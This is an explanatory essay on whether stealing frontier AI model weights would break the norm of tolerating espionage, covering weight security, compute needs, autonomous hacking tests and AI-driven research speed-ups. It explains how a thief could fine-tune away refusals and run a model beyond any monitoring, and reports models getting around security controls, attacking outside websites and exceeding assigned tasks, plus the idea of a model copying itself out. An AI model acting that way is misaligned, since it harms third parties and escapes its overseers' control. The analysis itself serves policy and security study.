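# Would the theft of frontier AI model weights end the toleration of espionage?

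## What is the espionage tolerance norm, and why might stolen AI weights test it?

The espionage tolerance norm is the practice by which states usually answer foreign spying with prosecutions, expulsions or sanctions rather than force. No treaty sets it out. Governments forbid spying on their own soil but spy on other countries themselves. People who work on AI policy now ask whether the norm would survive the theft of a leading AI model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how the model behaves.

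### What weights are and who holds them

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program turns a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many rounds of multiplication and addition, and turns the result back into text. A developer starts the weights at random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over a training run that can occupy thousands of processors for months. Whatever the model learns is stored in the weights. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, describe them as "the internal settings that shape how a model responds", which is close enough for most purposes.

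Nearly all the cost of an AI model's weights comes from finding the right numbers through training. Once training ends, the weights are stored in one file or a set of files, and a copy works exactly as well as the original. Anyone with a copy and enough inference compute (the processors needed to run a trained model, far fewer than training takes) can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge.

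Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability available at the time. Private companies hold their weights, and most of these companies are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The careers and research group 80,000 Hours estimates in *China's AI runs on American chips* that the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind. Most Chinese developers also let anyone download their best models, so nobody needs to steal those. The leading American firms generally keep their weights on guarded servers and sell access to the models. A thief would therefore break into a company's network, but the government would have to decide how to respond.

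This imbalance may not last. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without its weights, Ding and Anderson report, and China's Ministry of Commerce has proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. If that continues, China will also have secret weights to protect.

### How states treat spying

Spying is a crime under domestic law, but international lawyers usually hold that international law does not address it, a view that Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Why Silence Isn't Always Golden* disputes. Governments have settled on a narrow set of responses. They expel diplomats and swap captured agents. Against hackers who work for foreign states, the United States has relied for a decade on indictments and sanctions, starting with its 2014 charges against Chinese military officers (Kurosaki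 2026, *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*).

The clearest statement of the attitude behind these habits followed a theft from the United States. In 2015 the government disclosed that intruders had copied records from the Office of Personnel Management, its human-resources agency. The records included background-investigation files on more than 21 million people, which can help a foreign intelligence service blackmail or recruit officials. US officials suspected China, which denied responsibility. Michael Hayden, who had run both the CIA and the National Security Agency, called the theft "honorable espionage work", according to The Hill's *Ex-CIA head*. He said he would not have thought twice about doing the same to China, and that the shame belonged to the Americans who had failed to protect the files. Wittes (2015), the editor of the national-security site Lawfare, agreed completely in a short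 post there, *Michael Hayden*.

Donald Trump has made a similar point as president. In June 2025 the Fox News host Maria Bartiromo told him that China had hacked the American telephone system and stolen intellectual property. "You don't think we do that to them? We do," he replied, according to The Independent's *Trump leaves Maria Bartiromo speechless after suggesting US is hacking China*. Bartiromo had also mentioned fentanyl and Covid in the same question, so it is unclear exactly what he was admitting to. He was plainer in May 2026, on the flight home from a summit with Xi Jinping: "We spy like hell on them too." Defense One's *Trump says he and Xi talked US, Chinese cyberattacks, spying* (2026) treats this as a rare public acknowledgment. Neither Hayden nor Trump was talking about AI. Hayden had left government when he spoke, and Trump was defending a relationship he wanted to keep,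 so their words are better evidence of an attitude than of a policy.

The most obvious reason states tolerate espionage is reciprocity, since a government that called spying an attack would give the same argument to every country it spies on. (In *Espionage*, the philosopher Miller also treats reciprocity as a moral principle for how spies ought to act.) Deniability also helps, because a denial spares the thief from defending the theft in public and lets the victim drop the matter without seeming to surrender. China routinely denies hacking, and Russia denied the SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers reached American agencies through a software supplier. Spying is also useful, even to the country being spied on. An essay in Engelsberg Ideas argues that wars are more likely when states don't know a rival's plans, and that a contest between secret services can draw off hostility that might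 otherwise turn violent. An article at History News Network goes further and calls it a myth that espionage raises tension between hostile states, though it cites a 2016 study by Siobhan Martin that takes the opposite view.

The legal scholar Lubin describes spying as a liberty that places no duty on anyone else to tolerate it. On this view, victims choose whether to tolerate each theft, and they can stop even if they tolerated earlier ones.

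The norm has also had limits. In 2016 Hayden judged the Russian theft of Democratic Party emails to be "honorable state espionage" too, but, as The Washington Times (2016) paraphrased him, he thought the Russians had crossed a line by weaponising what they stole. Stealing emails is easy to distinguish from weaponising them, because somebody has to decide to publish them. The distinction is harder to draw with a stolen AI model, because the model is itself a tool.

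### Three claimed differences

People who think weights are a special case usually make some combination of three claims: that a thief can use them immediately, that they are valuable enough to be decisive, and that they equip the thief to attack.

The claim that stolen weights can be used immediately rests on a contrast with what spies usually steal. The personnel files gave China, if it was China, information about people, but its officers would still have had to find the useful names and approach them one by one. A state needs a factory to use a stolen blueprint, but it can run a stolen model with processors and some engineers. Kurosaki says the personnel files held information about a capability, whereas the weights are the capability. He overstates the case when he adds that a state which loses the weights loses the capability itself, because the thief takes a copy and, as Kurosaki himself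 acknowledges, the developer's model goes on working normally. The victim loses exclusive possession, and how much that is worth depends on how long the exclusivity would have lasted anyway.

The claim about magnitude is that a frontier model takes years of research and an enormous amount of money to build, that AI feeds into every other kind of national power, and that one successful theft could therefore let a rival catch up. Kurosaki calls the infrastructure used to train models a "force multiplier" for this reason. But if the gap between the American and Chinese frontiers is about six months, a theft gains the thief only about six months, and the stolen model immediately starts to become outdated. The claim is convincing only if six months will soon matter far more than they do now, or if the thief could use the stolen model to build better ones and so keep the lead it had stolen. David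 Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, evidently holds some version of the first view. He has described the American lead as only six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

The claim about offence is the most concrete of the three. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests and watch for misuse of the access they sell, but a thief who holds the weights can train the refusals away and run the model where the developer cannot see it. Hackers already like downloadable models because they can run and reconfigure them on their own machines. Ding and Anderson report that researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive work, but a thief with the weights could use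 it without those limits.

But the DeepSeek case also supports the opposite view, because the hackers did not have to steal the weights, which DeepSeek gives away. If 80,000 Hours is right that China will have a model as good as Mythos within months of the American one, theft would only make that dangerous capability available months sooner. Theft makes a real difference while the best models are both closed and well ahead, and less of one as either condition fails.

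The three claims affect some reasons for toleration more than others. They do not affect deniability, since a state can deny copying a model as easily as it can deny copying a personnel file. Reciprocity looks weaker, at least for now, because a country that holds most of the closed frontier models has little to gain from a custom that lets everybody steal them. The argument from usefulness hardly applies, because stealing weights reveals nothing about a rival's intentions and so does not make a war caused by misperception any less likely. But stolen industrial designs do not reveal intentions either, and states have generally answered those thefts with the usual penalties.

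### Three grades of breaking the norm

Much of the disagreement over weight theft comes from people using "break the norm" or "hostile act" to mean quite different things, so it is necessary to distinguish three grades.

1. **Harsher penalties.** The victim keeps to unfriendly but lawful measures, which lawyers call retorsion, and goes well beyond what earlier thefts drew. It might end all sales of AI chips to the thief's country, where in the past it would have indicted a handful of officers.
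2. **Breach of international law.** The victim declares that the theft violated its legal rights, which would entitle it to countermeasures: acts that would be unlawful if they did not answer another state's prior breach. It might break into the data centre that holds the stolen copy, erase it, and defend the intrusion on that ground.
3. **Grounds for force.** The victim treats the theft as it would treat an attack, and fires missiles at the data centre.

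The examples are invented, and the boundary of the lowest grade is unclear, because sanctions are already an ordinary response to espionage and somebody has to judge when they have become extraordinary. But the grades differ enormously in how much justification they would need and in what could follow from them. A person can consistently expect harsher penalties, doubt that the theft is unlawful, and rule out the use of force.

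Kurosaki's essay is about the second grade, though his remark that Hayden's shrug is harder to justify today could easily be misread as a call to treat weight theft as an attack. He argues that the United States has never committed itself to the rule that would make such an intrusion unlawful, so it would lack a clear basis for countermeasures if somebody stole the weights behind its defence systems. His argument does not involve force, and he says expressly that he is not urging Washington to adopt the rule.

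### The main answers

There is no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a frontier model. The nearest thing on record is an accusation of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another so that it gains some of the same abilities without access to the weights. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of doing this to American models through millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). Their advisory also suggests how American firms can protect themselves. It is a weak precedent for weight theft because the companies are accused of buying or disguising access to the models, not of breaking in to copy them. The lack of a confirmed theft is also weak evidence that none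 has happened. Copying a model leaves the original running as before, so a victim might not notice, and one that did might prefer to say nothing. Any answer therefore has to rely on what models can do, how states reacted to other thefts, and theories of deterrence.

One answer is that stealing weights would be ordinary spying. Hayden's reasoning applies fairly easily, since any competent service would take the weights if it could, the United States would do the same, and the remedy is better security at the companies. Someone who holds this view can still support punishing an attack carried out with the stolen model, because they treat the theft and the attack separately, as Hayden did in 2016.

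Others hold that stealing the weights would be a hostile act in itself, because the thief gains a working capability that the victim cannot recall. No one can assess this claim until its proponents say how serious a hostile act they mean. They also need to explain what retaliation would achieve. It would not recover the copy, so it must be justified by limiting the thief's use of the model or deterring future thefts.

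Another group wants governments to declare a red line, an act that a government publicly says will bring serious consequences, so that the thief knows the risk beforehand. Congressman Ro Khanna, who has written letters on weight theft, has brought the issue into American politics. One can favour a red line without believing that copying a file is inherently hostile, just as a country can forbid what it used to ignore. But a government that draws the line has to say which of the three grades it is threatening and decide whether its own spies may keep breaking into foreign AI laboratories.

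## What could a state do with stolen weights, and how soon?

A state that stole the weights of a frontier model could probably have the model working for a small team within days or weeks. Offering it to a whole population would take vastly more processors, and the state would learn fairly little from the weights alone about how to build the next model. But a small team of hackers can do a good deal of harm with the model, and the evidence for this grew much stronger during 2026.

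### What a thief needs besides the file

Most discussion of weight theft starts from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND that drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorts attackers into five categories by their resources and describes five levels of security. It concentrates on weights because everything expensive about a model goes into them. Estimates at the time put the training cost of OpenAI's GPT-4 at $78 million and that of Google's Gemini Ultra at nearly $200 million. RAND judged that to use the weights, a thief needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, which is the layout of the calculation that uses the weights.

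Neither the cost of running a stolen model nor the need to know its architecture is much of an obstacle. Even in 2024, inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. A thief may also be able to work it out from the way the weights are arranged. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, conceded in an interview that the weights do not always reveal the whole architecture and that the thief needs people who understand machine learning, but he called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" next to producing the weights (Rodriguez and Harris 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*).

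China has the people to run a stolen model. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing share of them stay to work. Free software for running large models also exists, because anyone who downloads an open model needs it. If the stolen model had an unusual architecture, the thief's engineers would have to write the code to run it, unless they had stolen that too. A laboratory that already runs its own large models would probably need days or a few weeks to get the stolen one working, though nobody has publicly timed this with a stolen frontier model. A state without such a laboratory would take longer.

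Getting the file out may be the slower part. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND notes that a company can more easily notice or block such a large copy. A terabyte takes a little under a day to leave over a connection of 100 megabits per second, and about three months if the company caps outgoing traffic at one megabit per second. Encryption also helps, since an encrypted file is useless without its key. But RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, citing Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is known to have involved a state.

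### One copy or a national service

The processors needed depend almost entirely on how many people will use the model. Suppose it has 1.05 trillion weights, and the thief stores each one in a single byte. The file is then 1.05 trillion bytes, or 1,050 gigabytes. A processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, a common size for AI work, can hold only part of it:

1,050 ÷ 80 = 13.1, so the thief needs at least 14 processors.

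Fourteen processors together hold 1,120 gigabytes, which leaves 70 gigabytes for the temporary data that a model generates as it works. That is tight, so a team would probably use two standard servers of eight processors each, with 230 gigabytes to spare. The team could also round each weight to half a byte and fit the model on seven processors, though this usually makes its output somewhat worse. Any government and many companies could afford this hardware.

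A national service would need far more processors. If one set of 16 can serve 200 people at once, ten million simultaneous users need 50,000 sets, or 800,000 processors. The figure of 200 is only an assumption, but even at 1,000 the thief would need 160,000 processors. The uses that an intelligence agency might want most fall in between. Ten thousand automated analysts reading intercepted messages would need about 800 processors at 200 per set, and perhaps several times that, because software does not pause between questions as people do. That is a lot for an agency to hide in its budget but not much for a large country.

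By these numbers, limits on Chinese computing power would discourage deploying a stolen model widely but would not keep a hacking unit from running one. 80,000 Hours puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's, and on 16 November 2026 Washington said it would restrict China's access to advanced chips further. To put a stolen model into general use, the Chinese government would have to take processors away from companies that use them to serve customers and train new models, and it would gain about half a year of progress over the models it already has. It could easily supply sixteen processors to a hacking unit.

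Chip limits may even make theft more attractive, because a country short of processors struggles most with training, and theft skips that step. Distillation similarly appeals to Chinese developers because it lets them draw on expensive American computation. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that distillation had spread from research into mainstream industry. It also noted that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. Stolen weights would reproduce them, because the copy is the same model.

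### Why the file teaches less than the laboratory knows

A rival could instead steal the knowledge of how to train good models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier framework to this knowledge, defined as the techniques and design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. It is valuable because the improvements compound. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months.

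Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of know-how about reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that uses people's judgments of a model's answers to train it further. A rival that had obtained the method before its publication would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every large language model it trained from then on. A thief who steals a weight file gains what they call "immediate, deployable capability", but only in one particular model. Using the know-how also takes processors, data and engineering skill, so a poor state could do little with a stolen training method except sell it.

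Know-how is also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, but its methods are spread across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Some of the most important ideas are short enough for an employee to give away in a casual conversation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated recruiting people or eliciting information from them as highly feasible for every category of attacker. Stealing know-how might help a rival more in the long run than stealing weights. It also looks more like traditional spying, and a rule against copying weights would not cover it.

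Very little of this knowledge comes with the weights, according to Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post that he describes as hastily written. He argues that the file gives away the architecture "but not much else". The exception is a model trained on the developer's own internal documents, because a thief could get trade secrets by asking the model for them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, so "not much else" may be slightly too strong, but the file alone still gives away little. A real intrusion might well yield more, and Banerjee expects that anyone able to copy the weights has probably taken many of the company's secrets already.

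Banerjee is most useful on motive, because he goes through the possible reasons for theft and finds several of them weak. A state such as Russia could not make money by selling access to a stolen model, since it lacks the processors and the robbed company could undercut it. Another government might pay $100 million or more for a copy, but he doubts the file is worth that if open models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Activists might publish the weights on principle. A state would be unlikely to, because being caught would be diplomatically costly, and the developer could prove ownership by planting a secret phrase that triggers a distinctive response. (He also lists the possibility that a model might copy itself out of the company, which would not be theft by a state at all.)

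The two remaining reasons do apply to states. One is to remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance, weapons work or similar ends. The other is to steal a model before its developer releases it and use it for AI research. Banerjee imagines an internal model that makes research five times faster and suggests that it would help a lagging country leap ahead. A country short of processors would probably gain less, because AI research consists largely of running experiments. The gain also depends on how long the stolen model stays ahead. Both uses work best in secret, so a victim might learn of the theft only from what the thief did next, if at all.

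### What happens to the safeguards

Companies restrain their models in several ways, and theft defeats nearly all of them. OpenAI says it trains GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it launched in September 2026, to refuse forbidden requests for help with hacking. It also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky and monitors what those users do. In a set of tests designed to trick it into giving such help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

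OpenAI's account limits and monitoring run on its own systems, so they would not constrain a thief who had copied the weights. The stolen model would still refuse some requests, because it was trained to, but whoever holds the weights can train it further until it complies. Developers teach a model to decline certain requests after it has learned most of what it knows, and the refusal training leaves that knowledge in place. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that, once an actor has the weights, there is "almost nothing" to stop abuse. The 91.5% figure describes the risk from OpenAI's customers and has almost no bearing on the risk from a thief.

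Reducing the hacking ability itself should hold up better. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent cut back the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A thief has less to unlock in such a model. But this would offer little protection if the company kept the fuller version on its own servers, because an intruder would look for that one.

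A stolen model would also have the original's faults. Over the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both reported incidents in which their models got around security controls and attacked other organisations' websites. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, reports that independent testers found Astra exceeding its assigned tasks. Nobody outside the thief's own agency would be monitoring a stolen copy. An operation intended as quiet spying could damage systems its commanders never meant to touch, and the victim would have no way of knowing that the damage was accidental.

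### What the hacking tests found

The best public evidence on offensive use comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. It builds simulated company networks and has models try to break into them without human help. One of these, The Last Ones, is small and weakly defended, and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later one in six. The later version was also the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

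AISI then built a much harder test, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research, which it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December. AISI did not deliberately plant a way into the network, which had stronger protections than The Last Ones. The model was given only the goal of gaining administrative control of the research division's computers.

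GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault, and GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier simulations. AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models solved it the first time AISI used it.

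AISI switched off the models' safeguards for these tests, so the results overstate what the public can do with Astra. They are about right for weight theft, because a thief would also run the model without safeguards. At $168 a run, a thousand attempts would cost $168,000. Even if a thief paid several times as much for processors, that would be cheap compared with a team of skilled hackers.

Some of the conditions favoured the models. An error in the network's set-up gave them direct access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to have to break into, so they effectively started inside. No security staff were watching, and some of Windows' built-in protections were off. Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible,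 and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. AISI regards its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

A state that held the weights would face fewer of the remaining obstacles. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's list: companies' safeguards and monitoring, the need to get into a network first, and the need to avoid or outpace its defenders. Theft removes the companies' safeguards. State hackers routinely break into networks, so they could bring the model to the point where AISI's test began. Avoiding detection remains difficult. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that Astra succeeded at evasion tasks 52% of the time, barely more than GPT-5.6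 Sol's 51%, even though Astra had reached 100% on simulated network attacks.

OpenAI's own classification is harder to interpret. Its safety rules reserve the label "Critical" for a model that can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met this threshold. Gooding describes the released model as the company's first to reach it, and says it found exploitable flaws in browsers and operating systems by itself. Irregular concluded that offensive use could pose "meaningful risk to real-world systems" but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Irregular's findings are compatible with a Critical rating if Astra meets the condition about finding flaws but falls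 short on complete attacks. Either way, a government that lost these weights could fairly call them a hacking tool.

Stolen weights would be an unusual hacking tool because a state could use the model to look for new software flaws. The hacking tools once stolen from the NSA exploited particular flaws, and each stopped working on a computer once the owner had fixed the flaw.

The claim that a state could use stolen weights immediately is weaker for biological and other weapons. Ding and Anderson report that Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, told an audience in Hong Kong that models' hacking ability "and soon the bio ability" would make real harm possible. But someone with a model that can explain how to make a weapon must still find materials and do the laboratory work, whereas a hacker needs only a network connection.

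### What attackers can do without stealing

Hackers are already using AI without stolen frontier weights. The NCSC has recorded a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, and ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the agency heard of more in November than in the previous six months combined. The attackers exploited weaknesses that were not new, and the tools gave them no abilities that ordinary hackers lacked. But attacks became faster, cheaper and more persistent, according to the summary of the agency's findings in IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*.

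Haigh estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to six months, so he expects them to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. If he is right, a thief who took Astra's weights at the end of 2026 would have that ability a few months before most other attackers. An intelligence service could do a lot in that time, especially if it planted hidden access to exploit later.

### The owner has the same model

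After a theft, the owner can still use the model to find and fix the same flaws the thief is looking for, and it normally has the model first. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview gives defenders this head start, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, reviewed security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it let the public download GLM-5.3. A company that does this work for three months before a theft leaves the thief with much worse targets, even if it never learns of the theft.

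This argument is stronger on finding flaws than on fixing them. Software makers can issue a fix within days, but it protects only the organisations that install it, and the recent attacks in Britain exploited known weaknesses. The NCSC now wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, not days, and to take systems offline if they are too old to repair. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that AISI's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He also said that the tools to resist AI-powered attacks already exist and only the urgency is new. A thief's best targets would therefore be neglected systems, such as those of a hospital or local council with old equipment, where fixes for the flaws the model's owner finds may never be installed.

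The owner would also have almost no head start if an intruder copied a model soon after training ended, before the company had offered it to any defender. The unreleased models that Banerjee worries about would therefore be more dangerous if stolen, for hacking as well as for research.

A state that stole Astra could also use it for defence, by finding and fixing the flaws that foreign spies had been using to get into its ministries and power stations. The victim's intelligence agencies might lose access that had taken years to gain, and their government would struggle to present the repairs as a hostile act.

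## Would one theft shift the balance of power?

A single theft would probably let a country that trails the United States in AI catch up, but the country would start to fall behind again almost at once. The effect could last much longer if AI models did most of the work of building better ones. Evidence from autumn 2026 suggests that this is getting closer, but nobody has shown that it has happened.

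People who want weights treated as a special case often call their theft decisive, a word that should mean more than "very harmful". Six months of better hacking could do terrible damage and still leave two countries about as strong relative to each other as before. Here a theft counts as decisive if it changes what the thief's country can force on its rivals, or refuse them, for longer than the stolen model stays near the frontier.

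### How far behind the followers are

A thief gains at most the gap between its own best model and the one it steals. 80,000 Hours puts that gap at six and a half months, using dozens of tests to measure how long ago American models scored as well as the best Chinese ones do now. The other estimates are personal judgements. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the gap at six to 12 months in an essay of 30 November 2026, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. David Sacks said six to nine months. Peter Haigh's estimate of four to six months covers only open models and their hacking ability. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind", but he wants permission to sell it more chips.

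These figures may understate what a well-placed thief would gain, because they mostly compare publicly available models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, found three unreleased models at Anthropic that had finished training between July and October. An intruder who took the newest would gain more than the public scores suggest. Chinese companies may also be holding back better models, which would shrink the gain by an amount outsiders don't know.

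Distillation already gives China some of what it would gain from stealing a model. 80,000 Hours reports that, based on computing power alone, researchers would expect China to be about 13 months behind. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that distillation closes roughly half the gap. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. If American companies stopped this, China's lag might grow back towards 13 months, and a stolen model would then advance China by about twice as many months as it would now. Better protection against distillation would therefore make theft more rewarding.

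### The shelf life of a stolen model

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time they would take a skilled person. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, gives METR's older estimate that this length doubles every seven months, and its suggestion that since 2024 the doubling may have taken only three to five. Suppose that it takes four, and that the thief trails by 6.5 months. The stolen model is then 6.5 ÷ 4 = 1.625 doublings ahead of the thief's own:

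2^1.625 ≈ 3.1

So if the thief's best model could finish tasks that take a person ten hours, the stolen one could finish tasks that take a person about 31 hours. The thief gets this gain once, and both sides keep developing new models.

| Months after the theft | Stolen model's task length, relative to the thief's own best | Victim's newest model, relative to the stolen one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 times | the same |
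| 2 | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 6.5 | the same | 3.1 times |

After six and a half months, the thief's engineers have built a model as good as the stolen one, and the victim is as far ahead as it was before the theft. The benefit of a stolen model therefore lasts only as long as the thief's original lag. To stay close, the thief would have to steal repeatedly, about every two months to keep the victim's lead below a factor of 1.4. Each intrusion could expose the operation, and a company that had noticed one theft would be harder to steal from again.

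The example assumes that both sides improve at the same steady pace, that the thief took the victim's best model and got it running immediately, and that having it did not speed up the thief's own research. It also combines a lag from one set of tests with a growth rate from another. The gain depends heavily on these inputs. It is only 1.9 times with METR's older doubling time of seven months, but eight times with Amodei's upper figure of 12 months' lag and a four-month doubling time.

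A threefold gain in task length also does not mean a threefold gain in power, because some abilities arrive suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol could not successfully attack the British AI Security Institute's hardened network, but its successor could. A country that stole the newer model would go from failing at such an attack to succeeding almost every time, so a lead of a few months can matter a great deal for a particular use while it lasts.

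The gap would also reopen more slowly if the victim slowed its own development. Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, partly to better protect its weights, and Amodei wants legislation that would control the pace of the whole industry. If the leading companies all paused, a model stolen on the first day of the pause would still match the frontier on the last day. A country that agreed to such a pause would have more to lose from a theft than one that kept advancing. By comparison, a six-week delay for security is a fairly small sacrifice, less than a quarter of a six-month lead.

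### Whether a short lead can grow

This changes if better models speed up AI research, because the country with the best model would then also improve the fastest. Suppose the leader worked at twice the old pace for a year while its rival kept to the old one. The leader would make 24 months of ordinary progress and the rival 12, so a gap of 6.5 months would grow to 18.5. If task length doubles every four months, the leader's models could then handle tasks about 25 times as long as the rival's. A theft at that point would close a much larger gap and also give the thief the model that had been speeding up the leader's research.

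There is now some evidence of a speed-up on this scale. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers studied the company's internal data over 11 weeks and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. On Anthropic's index of benchmark results, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

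Anthropic has gone further in the documents for its share offering, first filed on 26 October 2026 as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*. The company's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In an amended filing in early November, Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and on 10 November it said it had determined that it had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic based this on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. On 9 November it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The filing is therefore a forecast, and it deserves some discount because a company about to sell shares has a legal reason to disclose risks generously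 and a commercial reason to appear to be moving fast. METR was less reassuring than the system card in one respect. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Most of the reasons to doubt the estimate come from METR itself. It would not have been surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Benchmarks favour tasks whose results are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Anthropic's employees reported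 that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight because the figure came from casual polls and faster employees do not make the whole company proportionally faster.

Even a real doubling of pace is not a self-sustaining loop, in which each better model would shorten the time needed to build the next and the pace would keep rising without more people or processors. At Anthropic, people still do the research and use AI mainly as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full automation less than a year away. He notes that estimates of the speed-up rose from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 within about six weeks. But the last rise came from counting additional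 unreleased models, so it reflects better measurement as much as a faster company. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in that finding.

A thief would probably get only part of the speed-up. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had cut details from METR's report partly because publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If such a roadmap exists, some of the speed comes from how Anthropic uses its models, and the weights would not contain that. A thief as short of processors as China would also struggle to run the experiments that automated researchers proposed. However, METR's finding about training compute suggests that a company can speed up without buying chips any faster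 than before, which is encouraging for a country that can't buy them.

Stealing the weights would not put the thief ahead, because the victim would have the same model and usually more hardware. If research were automated, though, the theft could keep the victim from taking a lead that might be permanent. That would be fully decisive, even though the thief would gain only a chance to compete. A thief that could run its automated research at only half the victim's speed would still fall behind after the theft, and faster than it would have in an ordinary race.

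### Open weights as a lawful substitute

A theft is worth less if the thief could soon have downloaded something as good, and any government can download the open Chinese models. Mowshowitz reports that GLM-5.3, one of these models, could take over a Firefox browser for about $1,000 when a user opened a single webpage, so a government that wanted this ability in October 2026 did not need to steal it. GLM-5.3 relied partly on flaws for which Firefox's developers had published fixes but not yet delivered them to users. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, but failed in similar attempts on Chrome.

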